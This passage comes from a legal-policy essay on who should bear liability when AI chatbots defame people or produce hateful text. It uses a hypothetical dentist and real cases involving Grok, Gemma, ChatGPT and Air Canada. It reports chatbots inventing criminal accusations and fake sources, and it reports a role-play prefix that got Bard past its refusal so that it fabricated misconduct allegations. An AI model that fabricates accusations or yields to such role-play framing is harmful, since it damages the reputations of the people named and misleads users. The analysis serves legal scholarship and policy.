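AI companies can argue that the user is the publisher instead. As Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* explains, the argument is that a chatbot is a drafting tool like a word processor, the user decides whether to publish the draft, and a user who keeps entering prompts helps to create it. The comparison works when the user dictates the content, but a chatbot, unlike a word processor, can add false claims the user never supplied, such as a fraud conviction. It also doesn't help the company that each answer goes to only one person,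 because defamation law has always covered personal letters, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* points out.

A question can be defamatory too. "Why did Dr. Vale go to prison for fraud?" implies that Dr. Vale was imprisoned for fraud, and a user who asks a chatbot this in public has published the accusation. In a private chat, probably nobody receives it unless an employee of the company running the chatbot later reads the log.

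### Users who ask for a lie

Suppose a former patient with a grudge tells a chatbot to write a news story in which Dr. Vale steals from her patients. The patient is the only reader and knows the story is false, so Dr. Vale's reputation is intact, and neither the patient nor the company faces much risk from a libel claim. That changes when the patient shows the story to somebody else.

*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, a proposal from the James Madison Institute think tank, would treat the user as the speaker and free the AI company from liability whenever the user "requests, supplies, or steers toward" the false claim. This is reasonable when the user asks the chatbot to invent a scandal. But "steers toward" is too broad, because it also covers someone who honestly asks whether a dentist has ever been in legal trouble.

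Claimants are testing whether a company is still liable when malicious users request the content. Quinn Emanuel describes a class action filed against xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok allegedly made from a woman's photographs. She claims defamation because the images gave the false impression that they were real photographs. The users who requested the images knew they were fake, so her claim depends on other people having seen them without knowing this.

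### Claimants who elicit the text themselves

People who hear that a chatbot is defaming them naturally ask it about themselves. If the claimant is the only person who sees the answer, there is no publication. Getting a friend to ask may not help, because American courts may treat the claimant as having consented to the publication.

In a New York case reproduced by FindLaw, a tenant who suspected that a former landlord was defaming him had two people telephone the landlord and pretend to be landlords. The tenant then sued over what the landlord told the callers. The appeal court held that the tenant had consented to the statements by soliciting them through his agents, and that this was a complete defence. *Lee v. Paulsen*, a 1975 Oregon decision available on Justia, quotes the usual reason, which is that courts will not let a plaintiff "lay the foundation of a lawsuit for his own pecuniary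 gain".

The Restatement makes an exception for honest inquiries into a libel that is already circulating. A speaker who repeats the libel in reply cannot use the inquiry as a defence. This exception suits chatbots well, since asking may be the only way to find out what a chatbot tells people. But the New York tenant also said he was only trying to find out whether the landlord had defamed him, and he lost.

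This could matter a great deal in Robby Starbuck's case against Google. His 22 outputs have exact dates, five of them on a single day, as you would expect if he or his helpers were running the searches. Adams left for later in the case the questions of whether only Starbuck received the outputs and whether he used manipulative prompts to get the chatbot's "admission" of bias. Google can ask to see the prompts at trial.

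A claimant's own tests are still useful. Dr. Vale cannot sue over an answer she obtains herself a month after complaining, but that answer is good evidence that the company had not fixed the problem, and a reason to look for patients who received something similar. Her case is stronger if she asks the plain question a patient would ask and keeps the whole conversation.

### Users who post the answer

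Section 578 of the Restatement, reproduced by Yale Law Tech (2021), makes anyone who repeats a libel "subject to liability as if he had originally published it". Each repetition is a new publication, and naming the source does not excuse it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?* describes a Rhode Island case in which a newspaper reported a rumour that a developer was behind several fires. The newspaper added that some residents were stretching the facts and that fire officials suspected local children, but the court held in 1985 that the report could still be defamatory. Writing "ChatGPT says Dr. Vale was convicted of fraud" is therefore no safer than making the claim directly, although in the United States Section 230 may protect someone who pastes the answer online unchanged.

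In an American court, a private claimant can argue that a reasonable person would have checked the accusation before posting it. The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters support this argument, because the user read that ChatGPT makes mistakes about people and posted anyway. If the claimant is a public figure, a user who believed the chatbot will not be liable.

Some repetitions of a defamatory claim are privileged. Riehl evidently discussed the accusation with his business partner and with Alan Gottlieb. The Restatement protects people who pass on a rumour as a rumour when their relationship and the interests at stake make it reasonable, and calling the supposed victim of an embezzlement seems a clear case. If Riehl had printed the story, he would have had more trouble claiming the privilege for reporting on court proceedings, because it requires a substantially accurate report of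 a proceeding and *Gottlieb v. Walters* did not exist.

The clearest rulings against people who published AI-written libels come from China. In one case, a user asked an AI system for a video script about the death of a popular livestreaming host that would encourage viewers to look after their health. The user then asked it to add material from press reports, and the system searched several platforms and revised the text. The user recorded the revised script unchanged, including claims that the host had streamed for 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor ordered rest.

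The host's agency sued for 30,000 yuan. The defendant answered that AI had written the script, relying on published articles. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *AI Generation Is No Ground for Exemption* (2026), this defence failed because a person who publishes AI-generated text has a duty to check it. The defendant had neither verified nor named the sources, and could not prove the claims about the working hours and the pressure from the team. Viewers had already criticised the agency in the comments. The court ordered an apology and some compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) adds that the defendant had not labelled the video as AI-generated, which Chinese rules have required since September 2025.

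The second defendant, a man named Cao who ran a financial account on WeChat, behaved much worse. In August 2025 he gave an AI system a 1,700-character document and told it to write at least 10,000 characters accusing a listed investment company of inflating its profits and falsifying its accounts. The sources the system retrieved contained no such claims. Cao published the article and marked it "original". According to China Intellectual Property News's *User Who Published AI-Generated Rumours About a Company Held Liable* (2026), the Guangzhou Internet Court faulted him for supplying false material and using prompts that made the harm worse, and for publishing the result without checking or labelling it. He had to apologise and pay the company's losses and reasonable costs.

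The Beijing ruling is the more important of the two, because any court would hold someone like Cao liable. It makes a user who asked for nothing defamatory liable for the model's errors. English law would do the same, although the Beijing court based its decision on the user's failure to check the output. Both judgments are final, and neither report mentions a claim against the company that supplied the AI. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) suggests that a University of Tennessee coach's lawsuit may raise a similar question in the United States.

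### People who ask for hateful text and spread it

Prosecutors have a much easier case when a user asks for a leaflet that will make the neighbours hate a religious group and then posts it. The user's intent is enough, whoever wrote the words. The prompt may be the best evidence in the case, since people seldom write down so plainly what they want a leaflet to do.

Asking in a private chat is usually not enough, although British law also punishes possessing racially inflammatory material with a view to publishing it.

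As of December 2026, nobody appears to have been prosecuted for publishing hate speech that an AI system wrote, but an ordinary Irish case shows that prosecutors would not need a new law to bring such a case. The Irish Times' *Truck driver faces sentence for incitement to hatred over online refugee comments* (2026) reports that a Dublin jury convicted Graham Carey on two counts over an Instagram livestream. One count was for the words he used. The other was for distributing a recording likely to stir up hatred, a charge that would also fit someone who distributes an AI-generated speech.

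Intent is harder to prove when someone shares hateful AI text without comment. Some of the people who shared Grok's posts about Hitler presumably agreed with them, while others wanted to show how badly the product had failed.

### A public thread, step by step

Suppose a user of a social network asks the platform's chatbot, in a public post, what patients should know about Dr. Vale. The chatbot replies underneath that she was convicted of insurance fraud in 2019.

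The user has published only a question. But a user who knew from earlier attempts that the chatbot would make the accusation, and asked so that others would read it, may also count as a publisher, because common-law courts can treat someone who deliberately procures a publication as one.

When a chatbot replies in a thread on a social network, the company that runs the chatbot has published the reply to everyone who reads the thread. The Hamburg court took that view of Grok's post about Campact. The company that runs Grok also owns the network, but it would struggle to claim a host's protection for its own chatbot's words. If an outside business ran the chatbot's account, the network would have a much better claim to that protection.

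If a second user presses the share button, that is a new publication under the American common-law rule, though Section 230 probably protects the user. The law in other countries often requires more than a click, such as an endorsement or a deliberate attempt to widen the audience. A third user who shares the reply and adds "Stay away from this crook" is responsible for those words everywhere. If a fourth user posts a screenshot in a group for local parents a month later, that is another publication, to the readers whose opinion matters most to a dentist.

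Dr. Vale can also try to recover damages from the company for the harm caused by the sharing. Under the Restatement, the first publisher is liable for repetition that it had reason to expect, and a company that puts a share button under its chatbot's replies has reason to expect that people will share them.

If a chatbot libels a woman in an online thread, and she joins the thread to ask for its source, it may invent a court and a case number. The company behind the chatbot will then argue that she consented to this new libel. She should win that argument because her inquiry was honest, but she would be wise to complain to the company in private.

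### Businesses whose chatbots speak to customers

The best-known case about a deployer concerns an airline discount rather than reputation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

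Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and described it as "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The correct policy was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have known which page to believe. He awarded $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

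Lawyers often cite *Moffatt* in discussions of AI libel, and it supports them on the point that a business cannot escape liability by treating its software as a separate party. Beyond that it is only an analogy, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists among the elements of that claim a duty of care owed to the claimant and the claimant's own reliance on the statement. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer and bought a ticket because of what he read. Dr. Vale is not the health company's customer, and it was her patient who relied on the sentence about her conviction. She needs defamation law because her loss comes from what other people believed.

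Moffatt's case is also easier than Dr. Vale's, because an airline can check a chatbot's answers about fares against its own rules, while the health company has no file on Dr. Vale. Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022 and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

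A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A chatbot gave a user false information, insisted it was correct, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that Chinese judges ask whether the operator was at fault, and that they are fairly tolerant of inaccuracy but strict about illegal content. They seem to apply the stricter approach to false accusations. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) records that a court ordered Baidu to apologise because its AI answers had falsely described a lawyer as a convict.

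The health company is therefore a realistic defendant for Dr. Vale. In England or Australia, she could argue that it published the answer by offering the chatbot under its own brand. In the United States, she would have to show negligence. Blocking questions about named people would have been an obvious precaution for a service that exists to explain symptoms and treatments.

### Dave Fanning and the automated news feed

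On 11 October 2023, Microsoft's news site MSN carried the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" above a photograph of Dave Fanning, a veteran Irish disc jockey. The man on trial was someone else, whom the press cannot name because the court acquitted him. Hill and Hsu, writing in the New York Times, traced the story to BNN Breaking, a small outlet that had used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another site's article. The story appeared for hours on the default home page for anyone in Ireland using Microsoft's Edge browser.

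MSN removed the article the next day. In January 2024 Fanning asked the High Court in Dublin for permission to serve proceedings abroad on BNN. The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) describes BNN as a Hong Kong entity. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that he also wanted to sue two Microsoft companies and said the article portrayed him as a criminal and a danger to minors. No judgment appears to have followed.

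The headline was true and named nobody. It was libellous because it appeared next to a photo of the wrong person, so a check of the text alone would not have found the problem.

BNN has no obvious defence, since Irish law does not require proof of fault and BNN produced the page. Microsoft could invoke Ireland's version of innocent dissemination and say that it only displayed a supplier's article. But that defence fits Microsoft less well than a newsagent, because Microsoft's software selected the story and showed it to readers. Using software instead of an editor saves money, but it would be odd to treat the lack of an editor as reasonable care. Fanning could also ask what Microsoft knew about BNN when it accepted the outlet's articles.

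### Moving the cost by contract

Companies use contracts to decide who would pay for such errors. OpenAI's terms, as Crowell & Moring quotes them, had users "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". Business contracts often contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. A developer may promise to cover claims against its customers, or require customers to cover claims against the developer. The best-known indemnities from AI companies are narrow. Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment of 2023, for instance, covers copyright claims but not libel claims.

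None of this binds Dr. Vale, because she did not agree to it. On the same ground, Reason rejects the idea that a chatbot's disclaimer could work as a waiver. Suppose Dr. Vale wins $50,000 from the health company, and its contract makes the developer cover such claims up to $10,000. She can collect the full $50,000 from the health company, which then recovers $10,000 from the developer and bears the other $40,000.

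Insurance may not fill that gap. Ordinary American business policies cover libel under "personal and advertising injury." Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI, including one for that kind of injury. A health company whose policy contains that exclusion would owe Dr. Vale the same amount but would have to pay it from its own funds. If the company is small, she may never collect it.

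## Should developers, deployers or prompters bear the cost?

Courts and legislatures decide whether the companies owe Dr. Vale anything for a false answer, while contracts and insurance determine how the companies split the cost. Economists who study accident law usually start by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The developer can change the model, the deployer can limit what people use it for, and the prompter can check an answer before acting on it or passing it on. All Dr. Vale can do is complain once she finds out what the chatbot has written about her.

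### What a developer can do

A developer can train its model to decline questions that it would probably get wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the models took without searching the web. The o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways too, but declining half of the questions seems to have reduced the number of correct answers only slightly.

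OpenAI also tests its models on questions about people, using a benchmark called PersonQA. In April 2025 it reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Current models probably do better, and a false answer such as a wrong birthplace is not defamatory. Nobody appears to have published the share of answers about people that contain a false and damaging accusation, which is the most relevant figure here.

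Users can also get around this training by accident. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to answer a plain question about what the scholar Peter Henderson had been accused of, according to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, which he co-wrote. When the question began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct.

Another tool is software that compares each answer with the web pages the model used. If Wolf River's description of the pages Google cited is accurate, this check would have caught the invented lawsuit. It does not help when the source is wrong, or when the model answers from its training alone. Models that are given sources without such a check still make many errors. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four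 AI assistants. They found major accuracy problems in 20% and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Even text copied word for word can mislead. Google's search page once presented a passage about what not to do when someone has a seizure as advice on what to do.

A company could avoid the delay and expense of checking every answer several times by checking only accusations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh describes asking GPT-4 for law professors convicted of crimes. It named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when Volokh asked for details. He suggests that the software could recheck its answer whenever it seems to accuse someone of misconduct. The developer would have to test this carefully, since a model may also withdraw a true statement when a user questions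 it.

Retraining a model to remove one false story would cost far too much, so developers usually give it a short extra round of training on corrected examples. Software judges tone much more reliably than truth, so a developer worried about libel might use that training to make the model write only pleasant things about people. Henderson and his co-authors warn that such a model could omit true information about a sexual predator.

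Blocking a name is the crudest tool. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI restored David Mayer's name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

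While Turley's name was blocked, ChatGPT could not repeat a false story about him, but it could not summarise one of his newspaper columns either. The filter also affected other people who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write out the class list, and an employer who used it to compare job applications might have received no usable answer about an applicant with that name. The filter reportedly did not apply when other businesses used the same models through OpenAI's developer interface, so a health company's chatbot could still have repeated the story about Turley.

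### Liability after a notice

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) proposes a more precise filter. A draft section, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), describes how it would work. When someone reports that a chatbot has invented a conviction, an employee would check the report, and the company would then add the accusation to a table that its software compares with every later answer. A company that ignored such a notice would be publishing the accusation knowingly or recklessly, so even a public figure could win. Volokh would not make companies investigate genuine disputes, such as when a credible newspaper makes an accusation that the accused person denies.

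The filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences, but Volokh replies that the law would require only reasonable steps. He thinks a company whose model can pass the bar exam should have to prove that the model can't recognise a person's name next to an embezzlement conviction. People could also send false notices to suppress true accusations, as some do with copyright complaints. Asking for evidence would stop many false notices but not all, because some people have forged court judgments for this purpose.

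A more serious problem is that liability after notice gives the first victim nothing. Dr. Vale may learn of the accusation only after several patients have left, or never. A proposal from the James Madison Institute (2025) would explicitly require a claimant to prove both actual harm and the company's unreasonable inaction after adequate notice. In *Starbuck v. Google*, where Google received two letters before the disputed outputs, the parties could still argue under such a rule about whether the letters covered those outputs.

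### Liability for careless design

To help the first victim, Volokh would also let people sue over negligent design. A claimant would name a precaution the company should have taken, such as checking that quotations exist, or leaving out quotation marks if the model often invents quotations. Whether the company had considered the risk would also matter. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and advice on self-harm, but Volokh found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation.

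Ayres and Balkin would apply a standard of reasonable care even where the standard for a human speaker is recklessness. They argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. Developers would have to keep updating their systems as new problems appeared and warn users when a false answer was especially likely or harmful, though a warning would not excuse a careless design.

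Ayres and Balkin's rule would remove the actual malice requirement from cases brought by public figures, and the Supreme Court might not allow that. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed related proposals for Jotwell, sees some room for them but doubts they would survive, because the Court has recently insisted on a culpable state of mind in speech cases such as *Counterman*. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no fear of liability, and that the law generally protects readers no more than speakers. But the company that runs the program can fear liability and restrict the program's answers. Their rule is much easier to defend for private claimants like Dr. Vale, who already have to prove only negligence.

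Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley would also stop considering the defendant's state of mind, but they would add a safe harbour under which a company that followed agreed best practices would not be liable for the remaining errors. They worry that current law gives companies a reason to stay ignorant of errors. If a developer has staff correct false answers, a claimant may use the corrections as proof that the developer knew about the problem, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to look for errors.

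A safe harbour works only as well as the practices it requires, and the largest companies would probably have the most influence over those practices. Practices also go out of date quickly. A court could reduce both problems by treating compliance as evidence of care instead of a complete defence, but companies would then lose some of the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive.

Volokh gives the best objections to his own negligence proposal in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Juries may believe the wrong expert, and even a company that wins must pay its lawyers. OpenAI can afford that, but a small competitor may not be able to afford it or get insurance. A chatbot also can't reliably tell a public figure from a private one, so a company that trains it to be cautious about private people may make it vague about senators too.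 Volokh replies that makers of cars and other products face similar lawsuits, but he calls the question hard.

John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, thinks the greater danger is too little liability. He argues, in remarks Volokh reproduces in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, that a person often cannot find out which friends, neighbours or colleagues saw a false answer about them, let alone prove the harm it did. The record so far supports him, as no American appears to have won damages at trial for a chatbot's libel.

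Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) begins with whether the company owes the injured person a duty of care. If it does not, a court dismisses a negligence claim however careless the company was. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* quotes Bambauer's view that courts should begin by treating AI output like "Google search results or mass media products". A company offering a specialised medical or legal chatbot might owe its users a greater duty, as a doctor or lawyer does. Bambauer also considers comparing a developer to the parent of a wandering, precocious child, which would put the focus on how the developer finds and corrects recurring problems.

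Bambauer writes mainly about physical harm, such as when someone eats a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice. Her starting presumption does not settle Dr. Vale's case, because a search engine has immunity for other people's words that a newspaper lacks, and a chatbot that invents a conviction is more like the newspaper. Bambauer also warns, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, that existing duty rules may turn out to be too broad, too narrow or both.

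### Product liability and strict liability

The media law scholar Nina Brown would apply product liability to chatbots and treat a chatbot as defective if its design makes defamation likely. According to Kaminski's review, Brown's examples include training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational over accurate content, and failing to test.

Opponents reply that words are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a field guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher because liability could inhibit people from sharing ideas, according to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. That concern is weaker in a libel case, since publishers already pay damages for negligent falsehoods about private people. Courts have also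 treated aeronautical charts as products, and a chart, like a chatbot's answer, is useful only for the information in it.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle whether an AI system is a product. PolicyRisk lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer under the bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. They would still have to prove that the developer's conduct or product caused the harm, but a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident.

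In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. For Dr. Vale, much would depend on how the bill's final text defined harm, because ordinary product liability does not cover harm to reputation, and neither does the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That criticism is most plausible for claims that do not require proof of carelessness.

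Two more senators joined the bill in March 2026, but it had not become law by 3 August. On that date, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of the measures it follows as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law about intimate images. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Dr. Vale is a third party because she was never the chatbot's customer.

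The main argument for strict liability is fairness. The company earns money from the answers and can spread the cost over millions of users, while Dr. Vale would bear a large loss alone. Strict liability would also save her the cost of expert witnesses. The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason in 1980. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care has no reason to cut back a risky activity, but under strict liability it saves money by doing less of it.

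Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley object that strict liability could shut down a promising new industry. This objection was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, at least for the largest companies. But a company that reduces its liability by generating less text about people will omit true statements as well as false ones. The First Amendment may also rule out strict liability in American cases about matters of public concern.

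### Should warned users carry the risk?

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for some human mistakes. A developer would have to warn users about the risk and keep search records for a limited time. If it did both, courts would treat it as a distributor, like a bookshop. Users who carelessly spread a false answer would be liable as careless journalists are.

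The duty to keep records is the best part of this proposal, because it would let claimants find the readers Goldberg thinks they could not identify. It would also mean storing what people search for, which would harm their privacy. Treating the developer as a distributor is harder to justify, because the developer's system writes the text, unlike a bookshop, which only sells it.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh discusses a related argument that he calls perhaps the strongest case for immunity. The argument is that a chatbot's answer can be a useful starting point for research, even if it is sometimes wrong. The law often protects tentative information, such as a neighbour's report to the police of suspected child abuse. But the police are supposed to investigate, the law can punish deliberate lies, and the accused may get a hearing. A patient choosing a dentist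 has no duty to investigate a chatbot's answer, so a rule that puts the risk on users leaves much of it with the people the answers defame.

The case against users who publish is stronger. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice when someone asks a chatbot for damaging material about a public figure without caring whether it is true. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check an accusation before spreading it. They expect that duty to relax if models become reliable enough to trust. More responsibility would then fall on developers, who would have encouraged that trust.

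### A worked comparison of the rules

Suppose one company trains a model and runs a chatbot on it. The numbers here are invented. Each month the chatbot gives 10 million answers about named people, and one in 10,000 contains a defamatory error, which makes 1,000 errors. Most of these errors do no harm and a few lead to someone losing a job, so the average harm is $500 per error. The total is $500,000 a month.

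The company could add a filter that withholds accusations its software can't find in a source. The filter costs $100,000 a month and stops 800 of the 1,000 errors, preventing $400,000 of harm. It also blocks 100,000 useful answers, 1% of the total, and the company loses $1 of revenue on each. The filter is worth having because its total cost, $200,000, is less than the harm it prevents.

The company could instead block only accusations that someone has reported. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors repeat a reported accusation, and the company can stop 90 of those 100 for $20,000. If every victim with a valid claim recovers in full and there are no legal fees, the rules compare as follows.

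| Rule | What the company does | Monthly cost to the company | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $0 | $500,000 |
| Liability after notice | Blocks reported accusations | $20,000 | $455,000 |
| Negligence | Runs the filter | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability | Runs the filter and pays for the remaining errors | $300,000 | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability would both lead the company to buy the filter. Under negligence, a court would find the company careless if it went without the filter, because the filter prevents more harm than it costs. The two rules differ only in who bears the remaining $100,000. Liability after notice works much worse, because the company never pays for a first error and so has no reason to buy the filter.

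That ranking can reverse if enough of the errors repeat an accusation that has already been reported. A search summary, for example, may show the same false sentence to everyone who looks up a name. If 800 of the 1,000 errors were repeats and the company could still stop 90% of them for $20,000, blocking reported accusations would prevent $360,000 of harm. Adding the filter would then cost $200,000 and prevent only about $112,000 more. Notice therefore works well against a falsehood that stays the same but badly against a chatbot that invents a different crime each time.

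Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions about the filter when the blocked answers are worth more to users than to the company. Suppose each answer is worth $4 to the user, while the company still loses only $1 by blocking it. The filter now costs society $500,000, including the users' loss, and prevents $400,000 of harm. A court applying negligence could count the users' loss and excuse the company from using the filter. Under strict liability, the company would use it anyway, because the filter would cost it only $200,000 and save it $400,000 in damages. This is a good argument against strict liability for information, since people often gain more from a true answer than the company earns by giving it.

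The number of victims who sue probably matters most. If only one in five recovers anything, the filter saves the company $80,000 in damages under either rule, so the company will not spend $200,000 on it. Under both rules, the filter is worth its cost to the company only if at least half the harm leads to successful claims. If Goldberg is right about how hard these claims are to prove, access to records and cheaper procedures may help people like Dr. Vale more than a change from negligence to strict liability would.

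### Choosing between the three parties

None of these proposals would make the AI system itself pay. Gervais and Nay argue that attributing the system's conduct to people and companies serves the same practical purpose as legal personhood, without the drawbacks.

The case for making the developer pay is that only the developer can change the model, and one improvement protects people in every product that uses it. A developer also sees errors from many customers, so it can spot patterns that a single deployer would miss. Munich's judges used a similar argument when they held Google responsible for a system that only Google could influence. But a developer may not know what its customers do with the model. Training it to avoid accusations could make a chatbot for dental patients safer, but the same change could make the model useless for investigative journalists.

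The deployer knows the purpose, so the health-information company could refuse questions about named people and lose almost nothing. Bloomberg Government says that human review of sensitive topics such as crime or health can help a company show that it was careful. However, a person can't read every reply in a live chat. A deployer also can't retrain a licensed model and often can't inspect how the developer trained it. Making a small clinic pay for a hidden flaw in that model would be harsh and might push customers towards the few deployers large enough to absorb the risk.

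Whether prompters should bear the cost depends on what they do. Someone who asks for a lie, or posts an accusation without checking it, makes the harm much worse and could easily have avoided it. But the law has no reason to discourage honest questions. Most users also couldn't afford to compensate a ruined business.

A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer should take reasonable care in design and correct reported errors, and the deployer should limit the product to what it needs to do. The prompter should be responsible for asking for or spreading a falsehood. If both companies were careless, Dr. Vale should be able to collect from either and leave them to split the damages, since she can't tell which of them caused the false sentence.

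### Models that the developer cannot recall

This division is harder when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it.

Google releases the weights of its Gemma models. In autumn 2025 someone asked Gemma whether Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been accused of rape. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reports that Gemma answered yes and listed news articles that did not exist. Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive, and the company removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google kept Gemma available to developers and, according to Android Authority, said it had not meant consumers to use the model for factual questions.

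Blackburn replied that this solved very little. In her letter of 21 November, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she pointed out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and cited a figure of more than 200 million downloads. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and treated this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm.

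Blackburn is right that Google could not correct those copies, because it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence. One good answer does not show that a model always answers well, and Gemini may have used a web search or a filter that Google runs on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get those protections. Shutting down Google's models until it can control them, as Blackburn demands, would also deprive people of many uses unrelated to accusations.

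The legal position depends on who runs the model. Google ran Gemma in AI Studio, so it supplied the false answer there, much as OpenAI supplies ChatGPT's answers. When another business runs a downloaded copy, Google has released a tool that can write a libel, but the business sends the libel to a reader. A notice should therefore go to that business, which can add a filter or switch to another model. Someone who runs the model at home is both deployer and prompter, and an answer nobody else sees is unlikely to damage anyone's reputation.

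Google's duty would have to apply mainly before release, when it can still test the model and decide whether to publish it. Afterwards, it can warn known users and correct the versions it still distributes. The AI LEAD Act would limit a developer's strict liability when a deployer has made a major unauthorised change, which seems fair if the change caused the error. Who should be liable is less clear when a hobbyist removes a safeguard that the developer knew was easy to remove. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, but if courts applied that strictly to open models, developers might stop releasing them. Small companies and researchers would then depend more on the largest firms.

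### Why hateful text may need a different rule

The proposals for defamation assume that someone can identify a false statement, report it and claim compensation. But a paragraph abusing a religious group may contain no factual statement to check, and the group's members usually have no legal claim. In the worked comparison, victims would then be compensated for almost none of the harm, so neither negligence nor strict liability would make the filter worth its cost.

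Hateful text also poses a different technical problem from defamation, because software can look for abuse without knowing whether Dr. Vale has a criminal record. A 2021 study cited in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in nearly a quarter of its test outputs. Developers can reduce such patterns by labelling toxic passages during training and then steering the model towards text like the clean passages, as Google did with its PaLM 2 model in 2023.

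An abuse filter has to account for context. A historian may need to quote Nazi propaganda, and someone reporting harassment may need to repeat a slur. In 2019, researchers found that automatic hate speech detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. A company that had to pay for every hateful answer might block whole discussions of race or religion, and the people the rule was meant to protect would lose many of those discussions.

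Prompters' responsibility should also differ between defamatory and hateful text. AI systems often make false accusations in response to innocent questions, whereas a person who wants a hateful leaflet usually asks for one, and the request helps to prove intent. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful opinion, so none of these liability rules would give the state a general power to penalise the developer for it.

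A regulator is better placed than a private claimant to deal with hateful text that nobody requested, because it can test the system on thousands of prompts and look for patterns. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a similar argument about subtle errors that slowly damage public knowledge. They would require providers to reduce this "careless speech", although a single careless answer may have no identifiable victim. Extending that approach to hateful text would suit countries that already restrict it, provided the regulator also measured how much lawful discussion providers' filters removed.
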